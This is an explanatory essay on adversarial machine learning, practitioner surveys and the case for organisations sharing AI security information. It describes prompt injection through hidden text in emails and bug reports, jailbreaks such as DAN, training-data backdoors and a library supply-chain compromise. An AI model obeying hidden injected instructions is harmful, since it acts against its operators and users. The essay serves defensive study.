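# Can developers secure machine learning systems alone? The case for sharing AI security knowledge between organisations

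## What does it take to secure a machine learning system?

A machine learning system is a product made up of a trained model and the data, code, tools and hosting around it. Spam filters, face recognition gates and chatbots are machine learning systems. Attackers can target them like any other software, by stealing a password or breaking into a server. But a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An attacker can therefore also change what the product does without changing its code, by tampering with the examples or finding the right input.

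Computer scientists have studied such attacks for about twenty years as adversarial machine learning. For most of that time, the work was confined to laboratories. The field matters more now because many firms build products on models, usually ones that somebody else trained, and because security specialists doubt that the developers of these products know how to defend them. One proposal is for organisations to share what they know about attacks and defences, as American banks have done with ordinary cyberattacks since 1999.

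### How attackers get in

To build a spam filter, engineers collect emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions mostly match the labels. The engineers test the model on new emails and then deploy it to sort real mail. A large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, goes through more stages. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, better set of examples and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it becomes useful and refuses harmful requests.

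AI-specific attacks exploit how a model learns or responds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of these attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts them partly by whether they happen during training or after deployment.

Evasion attacks happen after a model is deployed. The attacker changes an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong output. For instance, small changes to images of stop signs have made vision systems misclassify them as speed limit signs.

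Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. The usual example is a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that kept learning from its conversations. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) recounts that users sent the chatbot abusive tweets, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse of its own.

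A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning that uses a trigger. For example, an attacker could add photographs of strangers wearing the same odd badge, all labelled "staff", to the training set of a face recognition gate. The gate would pass every normal test but open for anyone wearing the badge. The attacker needs to influence both the training data and what the camera later sees.

Model extraction requires only the ability to query a deployed model. By sending it many inputs and recording its answers, an outsider can build a copy that performs about as well as the original. Extraction is often a step towards another goal. For example, a spammer with a copy of a company's filter can privately rewrite a message until it gets past the copy, and only then send it to the real filter. In adversarial distillation, a related commercial practice, a developer trains a rival model on another model's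 outputs, at scale and against its provider's terms.

Two further attacks target language models. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads, so that it acts against the wishes of its operator or user. For example, an assistant that summarises email might open a message containing a line of white text that instructs it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks in which the user types the hostile text. A jailbreak is a direct attack, in which the user writes a prompt that gets the model to ignore its restrictions. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports that soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were working together on prompts that made it ignore its safety guidelines. One of the best known told it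 to play a character called DAN.

Lastly, a supplier, or someone who has broken into a supplier's systems, may tamper with a model or dataset before the developer receives it. For example, a firm that downloads a free model to save months of training may get one that contains a backdoor.

For a long time it was unclear how often criminals carried out such attacks. In September 2022 Musser and colleagues reviewed the cases in a catalogue run by MITRE, an American research organisation, and found only one that looked like a textbook attack outside the laboratory, the attack on the Twitter chatbot. They thought the catalogue severely undercounted attacks because victims avoid publicity. By 2025 Vassilev and colleagues wrote that attacks had worked under real-world conditions and that their sophistication and effects were increasing steadily. This is a stronger claim, but a demonstration under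 real-world conditions need not involve a criminal.

### Why a flaw in a model is not quite like a bug

Musser and colleagues set out four ways in which AI vulnerabilities differ from ordinary ones. Their account came out of a workshop that research centres at Georgetown and Stanford held in July 2022 with industry security staff, academics, lawyers and government officials. It is based on considered expert opinion, not measurement. The account has held up fairly well, although the workshop took place four months before ChatGPT appeared.

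A flaw in ordinary software is usually in particular lines of code, where a programmer can find it, but a flaw in a model comes from the training data and the training algorithm together. Two firms can run the same algorithm on different data and end up with different weaknesses, which neither can easily predict before training is complete. They also can't test every input afterwards, because there are far too many.

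A software company can fix a weakness by writing a patch and sending it out, but the owner of a model may have to retrain it at considerable expense, and the retrained model may do worse on honest inputs or have new weaknesses. Sometimes no fix exists. Vassilev and colleagues give part of the reason. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, so developers adopt defences because they seem to work and drop them when somebody breaks them. Firms will therefore knowingly leave vulnerable models online and try to limit the damage. The difference from conventional software should not be overstated, since system administrators already leave vulnerable servers running when patching is a nuisance, and a familiar remedy such as filtering the input may work when the weakness is in the software around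 the model.

Weaknesses also vary between versions of a model. Some companies continuously retrain their models on new data, so a flaw may disappear within days. Others send a central model out to many devices and fine-tune each copy locally. In both cases, an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on another.

Finally, it is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. For example, a man whose sunglasses defeat a face recognition system may be attacking it or just shielding his eyes from the sun. For ordinary software, the product's owner generally decides what belongs on the international list of known flaws. But Musser and colleagues point out that an AI product may not have an obvious owner, since one organisation can own the underlying model, another the fine-tuned version, and a third the patent on the training algorithm.

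Because of the variation between versions, an attack on one firm's model may not work on another's, and a warning about it would then be of little use to the second firm. But many products now run on a small number of large models, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that a weakness in one of these can affect a wide range of the applications built on it. The value of a warning therefore depends a good deal on whether the sender and recipient use the same underlying model.

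The security profession already has a public list that gives each known flaw a number (the CVE programme), a scheme for scoring how serious a flaw is (CVSS), and a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and waits to publish until a patch is ready. The workshop participants agreed that these were "likely broad enough" for many AI vulnerabilities, provided that security staff and machine learning engineers applied them together, and were not persuaded that AI needs a separate security system. They warned companies against handing AI security to an existing security team without extra training and resources.

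Coordinated disclosure looks like the hardest security practice to extend to machine learning, because it assumes that a patch will eventually arrive. One workshop participant argued that if no patch is possible, secrecy becomes more valuable, since publishing the flaw only helps attackers. Another argued that users should then be told promptly so they can protect themselves. The workshop did not settle the disagreement. The CVE list had also barely begun to cover machine learning. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a machine learning model, which concerned how model extraction could be used to get past a commercial spam filter.

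### Who can defend what

The term "developer" covers different roles. A model provider trains a model and offers it to others. An application developer builds a product on a model, usually one that somebody else trained. A deploying organisation makes the product available to customers or staff. One company can fill all three roles, but with language models they are often split between several companies.

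A hypothetical six-person software company sells a customer-service assistant. It rents a language model from a large provider and connects the model to order records and a refund system. A furniture shop buys the assistant and puts it on its website.

| Organisation | Defences it controls | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Choice and checking of training data; retraining; training against jailbreaks; limits on suspicious querying | See or decide how the shop handles refunds |
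| Software company (application developer) | Choice of model; the assistant's standing instructions; which documents and tools it can reach; filters on what goes in and out | Inspect the training data or retrain the rented model |
| Furniture shop (deploying organisation) | Which customer records to connect; whether a person approves refunds; when to switch the assistant off | Change the model or the assistant's code |

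Now a fraudster sends the shop a complaint with hidden text that tells the assistant to refund a sofa nobody bought. The provider may have trained the model to resist such tricks, but it cannot guarantee that the model will. The software company could have prevented the assistant from issuing refunds on its own, and the shop could have required an employee to approve each one. Any of these measures might have prevented the loss. Only the provider can make the model itself harder to trick for everyone who uses it, but the provider may never hear of the incident. The person best placed to notice is whoever does the shop's accounts, and they will probably assume it was a software error.

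If the software company had downloaded a model with open weights and run it on its own machines, it could have fine-tuned the model to resist the trick. It would also have taken on the provider's jobs, including watching for suspicious queries.

The example suggests that firms need to share information up and down the supply chain, whether or not they also share it with rivals. Musser and colleagues found that firms that noticed an attack rarely told their suppliers, users or peers.

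### Where the idea of sharing came from

The usual template for sharing security knowledge between organisations comes from the United States. In May 1998, President Clinton set out to protect banking, electric power, telecommunications and other critical infrastructure from attack in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998). He told officials to consult the owners and encourage them to create "a private sector sharing and analysis center", and he preferred participation to be voluntary. Clinton wrote of one centre, but according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, the government then asked each critical sector to set up its own organisation, and some had done so by 1999.

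These became the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), membership bodies through which firms in one sector exchange threat intelligence, or information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. NSTAC, a committee that advised the president on telecommunications, described the job as gathering, analysing, "sanitizing" and distributing this information. Sanitising matters because a bank will not report a break-in if its competitors can work out which bank was attacked. FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre, dates from 1999 and promises never to attribute information to a member without permission. Its alerts describe a threat, rate its severity and recommend solutions. The telecommunications industry had its own centre by early 2000.

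The idea reached AI indirectly, through an appendix of research questions in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report mainly about attacks that people carry out with AI. The appendix described ISACs as "somewhat analogous" to an arrangement under which only trusted organisations would receive especially hazardous AI capabilities, such as ones suited to automated hacking. Restricting access to capabilities is different from sharing warnings about threats, as ISACs do. The report recommended no such body, and one of its open questions was what the benefits and limitations of existing ISACs had been.

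Musser and colleagues made the proposal in its more familiar form, for attacks on AI systems. They recommended that organisations that deploy AI should pursue ways to share information, whether through regular informal meetings or a formal body with an office and a database. Several participants from industry and government had said that they would benefit from regular exchanges but had no network for them. Public databases of AI failures existed, but they relied on press reports and mostly covered accidents and misuse.

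A year later, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out a roadmap for legislation. It only encouraged committees to "explore whether there is a need" for an AI-focused ISAC, which would link AI companies with the federal government and help to monitor "AI risks". That term could cover nearly anything, from a poisoned dataset to a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon. Companies and open projects have since formed their own coalitions, and the US government has planned an AI-ISAC.

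### Four claims

The case for sharing bundles together several claims that need separate evidence:

- Developers lack the expertise to defend machine learning systems.
- Developers lack the resources to do it.
- Some of the necessary tasks are impossible for any single firm, however skilled or rich.
- Sharing coalitions are the remedy.

Kakkad and colleagues write that neither security professionals nor machine learning professionals have the tools or knowledge to test AI systems thoroughly. Their industry survey had 12 respondents, so it cannot give much support to such a strong claim. Musser and colleagues are more cautious and say that many security teams may lack the skills to detect an attack on a model.

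Securing a machine learning system takes both resources and knowledge, and an organisation can have one without the other. One participant in the 2022 workshop said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code and that adding defences "can take hundreds". An engineer may know how to write that code but lack the time to do so before launch, while a company with plenty of money may have nobody who knows what to spend it on.

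Impossibility is the most interesting of the four, because neither training nor money would fix it. The six-person software company cannot retrain a model that it rents. A bank cannot see the attack that a fraudster tried on another bank last week, however large it is or however good its engineers are.

Even if all of these complaints are justified, it does not follow that developers should form coalitions. A developer who lacks knowledge can take a course or hire a consultant. One who lacks money can buy a product with the defences built in, which is what Brundage and colleagues thought most potential victims would need. They argued that small firms and individuals depend on protection that somebody else has "baked into widespread technology" or offers cheaply. They expected the cheap protection to come mostly from the technology giants, which would then hold more data and power, or else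 from non-profit organisations. The shop in the sofa example might benefit more from a telephone number at the model provider than from joining any group.

Even if developers were expert, well funded and capable of every task on their own, sharing their findings might still save them a great deal of work, and a coalition could be worth having for that reason alone.

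## Do developers know how to defend the systems they build?

When researchers first asked, around 2020, developers mostly did not know how to defend the systems they built. Awareness seems to have improved since then, but there is much less evidence that competence has. The studies are small and the most quoted numbers predate ChatGPT, so they are more useful for understanding how the problem arose than for estimating how large it is now.

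### Studies from 2020 to 2023

Later researchers usually start from *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, a study by Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020). The team interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. At some smaller firms, one person did both jobs. Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 out of 28, which looks like a mistake.

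All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it, all of them large companies or government bodies. One security analyst, who was busy with targeted phishing emails and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts also assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against attack, because the large companies behind these toolkits must have tested them.

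The sample included no start-ups. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, and another 12 were in fields such as healthcare, banking and government. The researchers had picked organisations with fairly mature machine learning work. Organisations like these were likely better prepared than most, so the results probably overstate how prepared the industry was at the time.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, put similar questions to individuals. Between July and October 2020 they advertised an online questionnaire on social media and in machine learning groups. Of the 1,471 people who clicked on the link, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. (Some later papers give other figures; Kakkad and colleagues report 72.) The questionnaire briefly explained four attacks, namely poisoning, evasion,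 impersonation (imitating a victim's data to fool a recognition system) and model inversion (recovering training data from a finished model). Among the respondents, 24% had never heard of any of them.

Yet 65% called securing models important or very important. Those who thought it important knew no more about it than the others (the correlation was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero in a sample this size). Years of experience in machine learning correlated with greater awareness (0.36), but academic degrees and company size showed no clear effect. Only 30% had learned about the subject at university.

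The paper's title is a little unfair to the respondent it quotes, who added that their systems were "research oriented rather than production oriented". The survey's introduction announced the topic and participants were unpaid, so those who took part were probably more interested in security than average. If so, 24% is an underestimate for the profession in 2020. The announcement may also have encouraged people to call security important.

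For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at small European start-ups. They asked each participant to draw the system they worked on and discuss possible threats to it. Participants kept switching between attacks on models and ordinary security, and might start a sentence on evasion and finish it on cryptographic keys. Most lacked the understanding needed to secure a system in production, and more than a third felt insecure about the subject, even though nine of the 14 who filled in a background form had doctorates.

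Some of the blurring may be sensible. The participants thought about whole workflows, while academic papers usually consider a single model, and a real attacker has no reason to target only the model. Two large multinationals refused to take part in the study after internal risk assessments. Companies that worry about exposing their weaknesses may therefore be missing from studies like this one.

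*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the largest of the early studies, used questionnaires to ask 139 practitioners about actual attacks on their systems. The researchers had messaged many of them directly in online communities. Twenty-four respondents (17.3%) said that somebody had bypassed one of their AI systems or workflows. From the descriptions, the researchers could identify only five AI-specific attacks. Six of the other incidents were data breaches, four were ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine were too vague to classify.

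Two of the five cases concerned image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents were not sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the most detailed case, a partner firm's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

About half of the respondents rated their risk of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17% rated it high or very high. The researchers also included an invented attack among the real ones, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any of the ratings.

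By this point it was fairly clear that few firms defended their models, but much less clear why. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tried to find out in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewing 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each. They recruited participants through the freelancing site Upwork and did not mention security in the advertisement, which avoids one of the biases in the earlier survey by Boenisch and colleagues.

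Nearly half of the 21 participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had any defence against it. Nobody monitored a deployed model for attacks, and only one person had tested a model for such weaknesses in advance. Another had promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model. This is a decent way to find odd inputs but is unlikely to find a carefully computed attack. The participants were all between 23 and 37, and freelancers may differ from permanent staff. Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from the sample.

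### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) still cites the 24% figure to describe the current state of the field. But respondents answered that questionnaire in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and its four attacks did not include prompt injection. The figure is therefore poor evidence about people who build on language models today.

The clearest sign of change is among organisations that adopt AI tools. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, published in January, 64% of organisations reported having a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% checked them once, and roughly a third had no process.

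The survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries, according to the accounting magazine AB, far more than any of the academic studies. But they were executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector leaders, most of whom do not build models. A process for assessing a tool might also be just a form that the vendor fills in. The rise from 37% to 64% is good evidence that organisations now take the question seriously, but it does little to show that anybody on the staff could recognise a poisoned dataset.

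Kakkad and colleagues found that, among their 12 respondents, practitioners who had studied or worked in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models. A background in machine learning showed no such link. If this is right, developers without a security background are less likely to worry about attacks on the models they build.

The result is very fragile. Researchers usually accept a link if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The figure was 3.5% for work experience in security and 5.6% for work experience in machine learning. In a group of 12, one different answer could easily have moved either figure across the 5% threshold. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left only two to compare them with. Some respondents came from a cybersecurity conference in 2023, so the answers may also be much older than the paper.

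Attacking what developers have built is a more direct way to find out what they know. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025. Both products were for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and operates software tools. Both were proprietary, with stricter development and review than open-source projects usually get.

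One product was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs bugs in code, and the other was a platform on which customers could build their own agents. The testers ran their own commands on the machines that hosted each service. With the coding assistant, an outsider could do this by hiding instructions in a bug report where a human reader would not see them.

Afterwards the testers asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The coding assistant's team thought that a user who asked the assistant to look at a bug report had consented to "any and all actions" that followed. The team also kept lists of permitted and forbidden commands and trusted the existing cloud infrastructure and its monitoring, which had worked well for ordinary applications.

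All of these approaches failed, though none sounds negligent. Users cannot meaningfully consent to instructions they cannot see. Some permitted commands could launch forbidden ones. The monitoring did not flag the agent's actions because they came from a trusted internal service. The designers of the agent-building platform had imposed few restrictions because they assumed customers would add safeguards before putting an agent to real use.

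Unlike the analyst who found the whole subject futuristic, the coding assistant's developers knew that an agent's commands could be dangerous and had worked to restrict them. But they did not understand how agents fail, and their experience with ordinary applications had probably misled them. A questionnaire that asks people whether they have heard of prompt injection would not reveal this gap.

Two tests cannot show how common such mistakes are, especially since penetration testers tend to publish the tests that found flaws. Eykholt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that agents can now be attacked in more ways than typical developers and users have the expertise to handle. Their results are consistent with that conclusion but do not prove it, and ordinary isolation of the hosting machines would have limited the damage in both cases.

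They also reviewed OpenClaw, an influential open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its developers clearly understood the danger and had added several layers of protection. But the resulting rules about who and what to allow were so complicated that users could easily misconfigure them. Developers' expertise does not help much if users also have to be experts to use the product safely.

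Practitioners ask for fairly modest help. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners tried three methods of threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system, how, and what to do about it. They gave the highest ratings to the method that came with software support and a catalogue of threats specific to generative AI. They also wanted checklists and short training sessions.

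The people Mink and colleagues interviewed had similarly wanted defences built into the libraries and cloud platforms they already used, but none of them knew of any such tools. Yet Kumar and colleagues had listed several toolkits for testing models three years earlier, so part of the problem was that existing tools had not reached the people who needed them.

### Ignorance, lack of time, or a considered judgement

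A developer may leave a model undefended because they do not know about the threat, because they know but lack the time or authority to deal with it, or because they have decided that attacks are too rare to matter. The reason matters to the case for sharing, since a warning about a new attack is most useful to somebody who had not heard of it and is free to act on it, and does little for a team whose manager will not give them a week to respond.

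The evidence that developers simply lacked security knowledge is strongest for the years before 2023. Boenisch et al. and Kumar et al. both found that this was common, and Mink et al. traced where the gap came from. Participants in the Mink study had security training at work that covered matters such as passwords and phishing. None had learned about attacks on models from an online course, and several had heard of them only through podcasts, blogs or social media. Three had encountered the subject at university. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence concretely.

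Lack of time and mandate gets less attention, although it came up often in the same interviews. One engineer said that projects left "no time nor energy" for defences. Another participant, who worked on military intelligence and was the only one with specialist colleagues, estimated that adequate protection would take three or four experts and cost millions of dollars a year. Several assumed that security was somebody else's job, often without checking whether that person knew anything about models. Boenisch and colleagues likewise found companies of various sizes where nobody was responsible for securing models. In the Microsoft study, 28 organisations called AI security important but only six would assign staff to it, which lack of time and mandate also explains better than ignorance does.

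These two causes can reinforce each other. Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues mostly learned what a project, client or employer required, and clients and managers rarely knew enough about machine learning security to require it. Developers who have never heard of data poisoning will not ask for time to prevent it, and their managers will not offer any if they haven't heard of it either.

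Grosse and colleagues, who asked respondents for their reasons, are the main source for the view that developers have considered the threat and dismissed it. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, which 14 people gave, was that no outsider could access their training data. Nine said that the attack did not apply to their kind of product, and eight doubted that anyone would bother. Some of these answers are quite convincing. One respondent's data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, which gives an outsider few ways to tamper with it.

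Other dismissals look like considered judgements but rest on a misunderstanding of the attack. One participant told Mink and colleagues that manipulated inputs were not a serious worry, because an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's internal systems. But the company let outsiders send queries to its models, which is all such an attack needs. In a survey, this person would have counted as having weighed the risk and found it low. Grosse and colleagues found a few similar cases, in which respondents dismissed evasion by citing the quality of their training data, even though evasion happens after training.

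Grosse and colleagues also found that people who knew more about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks. This suggests that low concern does not come from being well informed. The evidence is not conclusive, because people who are already worried may read more about the subject, and specialists in any danger are somewhat inclined to think it important.

### Is it reasonable not to worry?

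Developers have limited time, and phishing and stolen passwords are proven dangers. If hardly anybody attacks models, a firm may be right to spend its security budget elsewhere. Appel points out that defences cost money and often make a model less accurate, and several research groups have complained that academic attacks assume conditions unlike those in real products. The early data gave sceptics a strong case. Grosse and colleagues' respondents described twice as many data breaches and ordinary attacks as AI-specific attacks, and Musser and colleagues found only one textbook attack outside the laboratory in the catalogue they reviewed in 2022.

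However, Mink and colleagues cite more cases. In one, attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, so that it flagged harmless files. In another, attackers got past face recognition at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, to impersonate customers.

It is also hard to know how many attacks went unnoticed. A firm that does not monitor its models can truthfully report that it has seen no attacks. Some attacks would have come to light anyway through lost money or angry customers, so a lack of reports is still weak evidence that attacks are rare.

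Prompt injection has since weakened the sceptics' case. Microsoft's Security Response Center describes indirect prompt injection as one of the most common techniques in real incidents, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, ranked prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models.

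Neither statement shows how often these attacks happen. A ranking of risks does not count attacks, and a company's response centre hears from researchers who have found a flaw as well as from victims. A small firm still has no good estimate of its chance of suffering such an attack this year.

Developers can ask who is able to feed text or data to their model. People who dismissed poisoning and evasion usually argued that outsiders had no access, which was plausible for many products at the time. The participants in the study by Mink and colleagues worked on tasks such as forecasting sales and classifying oil and gas reserves, often with a company's own data. Developers of such systems can probably still give attacks on the model fairly low priority. The argument fails for an assistant that reads incoming email, because anyone who knows the address can write to it. If the assistant can also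 issue refunds, its developers have good reason to worry even without reliable figures on how often such attacks happen.

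## What can even a well-staffed company not do alone?

Suppose a company has fixed every problem described in the practitioner studies. Its engineers understand attacks on models, its managers give them time to build defences, and someone is clearly responsible for the result. The company would still see only the attacks on its own systems, rely on models and code from other organisations, and be unable to afford to keep out the most capable attackers.

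### Each firm sees only its own attacks

Imagine that criminals send the same hidden instructions to the customer-service assistants of 20 firms, and that each firm has a 5% chance of noticing. A firm on its own will miss 19 such campaigns out of 20. If the firms tell one another what they notice, they all learn of the campaign unless every one of them misses it. When the firms' chances are independent, the probability that all 20 miss it is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one notices is therefore

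1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

To do as well alone, a firm would have to become about 13 times better at noticing attacks.

Much of this gain depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that half of all campaigns are invisible to everyone, and that each firm notices any of the rest with probability 10%. Each firm still notices 5% of campaigns overall, so nothing looks different from inside the firm. But the chance that at least one of the 20 notices a given campaign falls to

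0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20) ≈ 44%.

This is still nearly nine times what one firm manages alone, but adding more firms soon stops helping. The independent version gives more than 99% with 100 firms, while the version with invisible campaigns can never exceed 50%, however many firms join.

The percentages are made up, and real ones would be very hard to get because nobody can count the attacks that everyone missed. Both versions also assume that a firm that notices an attack tells the others and that the others can use the warning. The firm may have commercial reasons not to tell them.

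Real firms probably share blind spots. If 20 assistants run on the same model behind the same commercial filter, a message that slips past one will probably slip past them all. Using different models may not prevent this. According to the OECD's *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, recent research suggests that attackers can adapt some prompt injections to work on several models, although the evidence is still developing.

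Firms that use the same model can benefit most from each other's warnings, but they are also the most likely to miss the same attacks. A coalition would therefore do best with members who run similar models but monitor them in different ways.

Everyone may also miss the same campaign because the attackers are skilled. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to prevent the theft of models, the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Many of those who worked in national security said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. These experts knew about the attacks, but a group made up only of companies might never hear of them, however many members it had, unless a government passed the information on.

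Even when a company notices an attack, other organisations often don't learn of it until it happens again, according to Gekker, Steratore and colleagues in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). This is an expert judgement, as they give no count, but it fits the earlier finding by Musser and colleagues that firms rarely told anyone about attacks. Of the limits on a company working alone, sharing could most directly ease its inability to see attacks on others.

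### Relying on other people's models and code

Like the six-person software company in the sofa example, a bank with hundreds of security engineers cannot inspect or retrain a model it rents. Its engineers could test the model far more thoroughly, but a backdoor stays hidden until somebody supplies the trigger, which the engineers would have to guess.

The OECD article describes 2025 work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which as few as 250 malicious documents could be enough to put a backdoor into models of very different sizes. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a significant share of a model's training data. Other developers may then build on the poisoned model without ever handling those documents, and techniques for detecting such models do not yet work reliably across all models and settings.

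That evidence comes from experiments. The best documented recent real-world case of one compromised supplier affecting many companies involves poisoned code in LiteLLM, a free, open-source library that lets an application send requests to models from many companies. Developers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public code registry, where it gets 15 to 20 million downloads a week.

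The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool that developers use to scan software for security flaws. On 19 March 2026, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers changed the version labels in one of Trivy's public repositories to point to a malicious release. On 24 March, LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying a version. The malicious scanner stole the token, a kind of password, that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI.

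The attackers then published two altered versions of LiteLLM. The malware in them ran as soon as somebody installed the package, collected passwords and keys from the machine, and sent them to the attackers, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits the discovery to Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch.

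The discovery involved a good deal of luck, because a bug in the malware made it keep launching copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code. Somebody might still have noticed eventually, but probably not the same day.

Thirteen users reported the package to PyPI. The first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes after that. By PyPI's count, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

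Other accounts give smaller numbers. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), says that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites an analysis that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. That is about 1,000 downloads a minute, compared with about 800 from PyPI's figures, so the accounts differ mainly on how long the packages were up. None of these figures is a count of victims, because one company's automated systems may install the same package many times.

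The same analysis found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. A developer could therefore have installed the malware without choosing to use LiteLLM.

Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had hit it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The start-up, valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to unconfirmed reports, this included customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects.

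In June, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told the company's experts that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal information. (The notice calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", but that describes Trivy.) The damage had spread from a security scanner to a library, then to a data supplier, and then to people who had probably never heard of either tool.

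This was an ordinary attack on the surrounding code rather than an AI-specific one, since the malware did not alter any model. In another such attack, in May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the equivalent registry for JavaScript, and of the Python library from Mistral, a French model provider. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack explains that LiteLLM was not affected this time because it does not use Mistral's library.

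LiteLLM became the source of another attack in October, this time through its own mistake. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key the company had put in a public repository in May. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). An attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's repositories and upload a malicious version, which the security firm Wiz found had been downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins could reach.

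LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March, but LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious release on 21 October. A signature is supposed to prove that a package comes from its maker, yet a customer who checked the signature on this release would probably have found it valid.

Customers could have protected themselves to some extent. The malicious versions in the March attack did not reach people who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle that keeps each component at a set version, according to the company's *Security Update* (2026). PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", which means not installing any release until it is, say, three days old. A cooldown would have worked in both cases, but only because other people installed the packages sooner, noticed something wrong and reported it. A firm that waits is therefore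 relying on others, whether or not it belongs to a coalition.

Sharing can therefore partly reduce dependence on suppliers. The 13 reports protected everyone who had not yet installed the package. Anyone who had installed it had already run the malware, so a warning could only prompt them to change their passwords and keys before somebody used them. A public warning also does not necessarily end an attack. At Mercor, the intruder still had access up to six days after PyPI removed the package.

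A coalition also cannot give its members access to a rented model's training data. Members could pool their test results, which might reveal a backdoor that no single customer had found. But if the provider then refuses to let customers inspect its data or to retrain the model, they need a contract or a law that requires it to do so.

### What it costs to keep out a state

The companies that train the largest models face the same problems with suppliers, and they also own model weights that foreign intelligence services might want to steal. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring, and without paying to train it.

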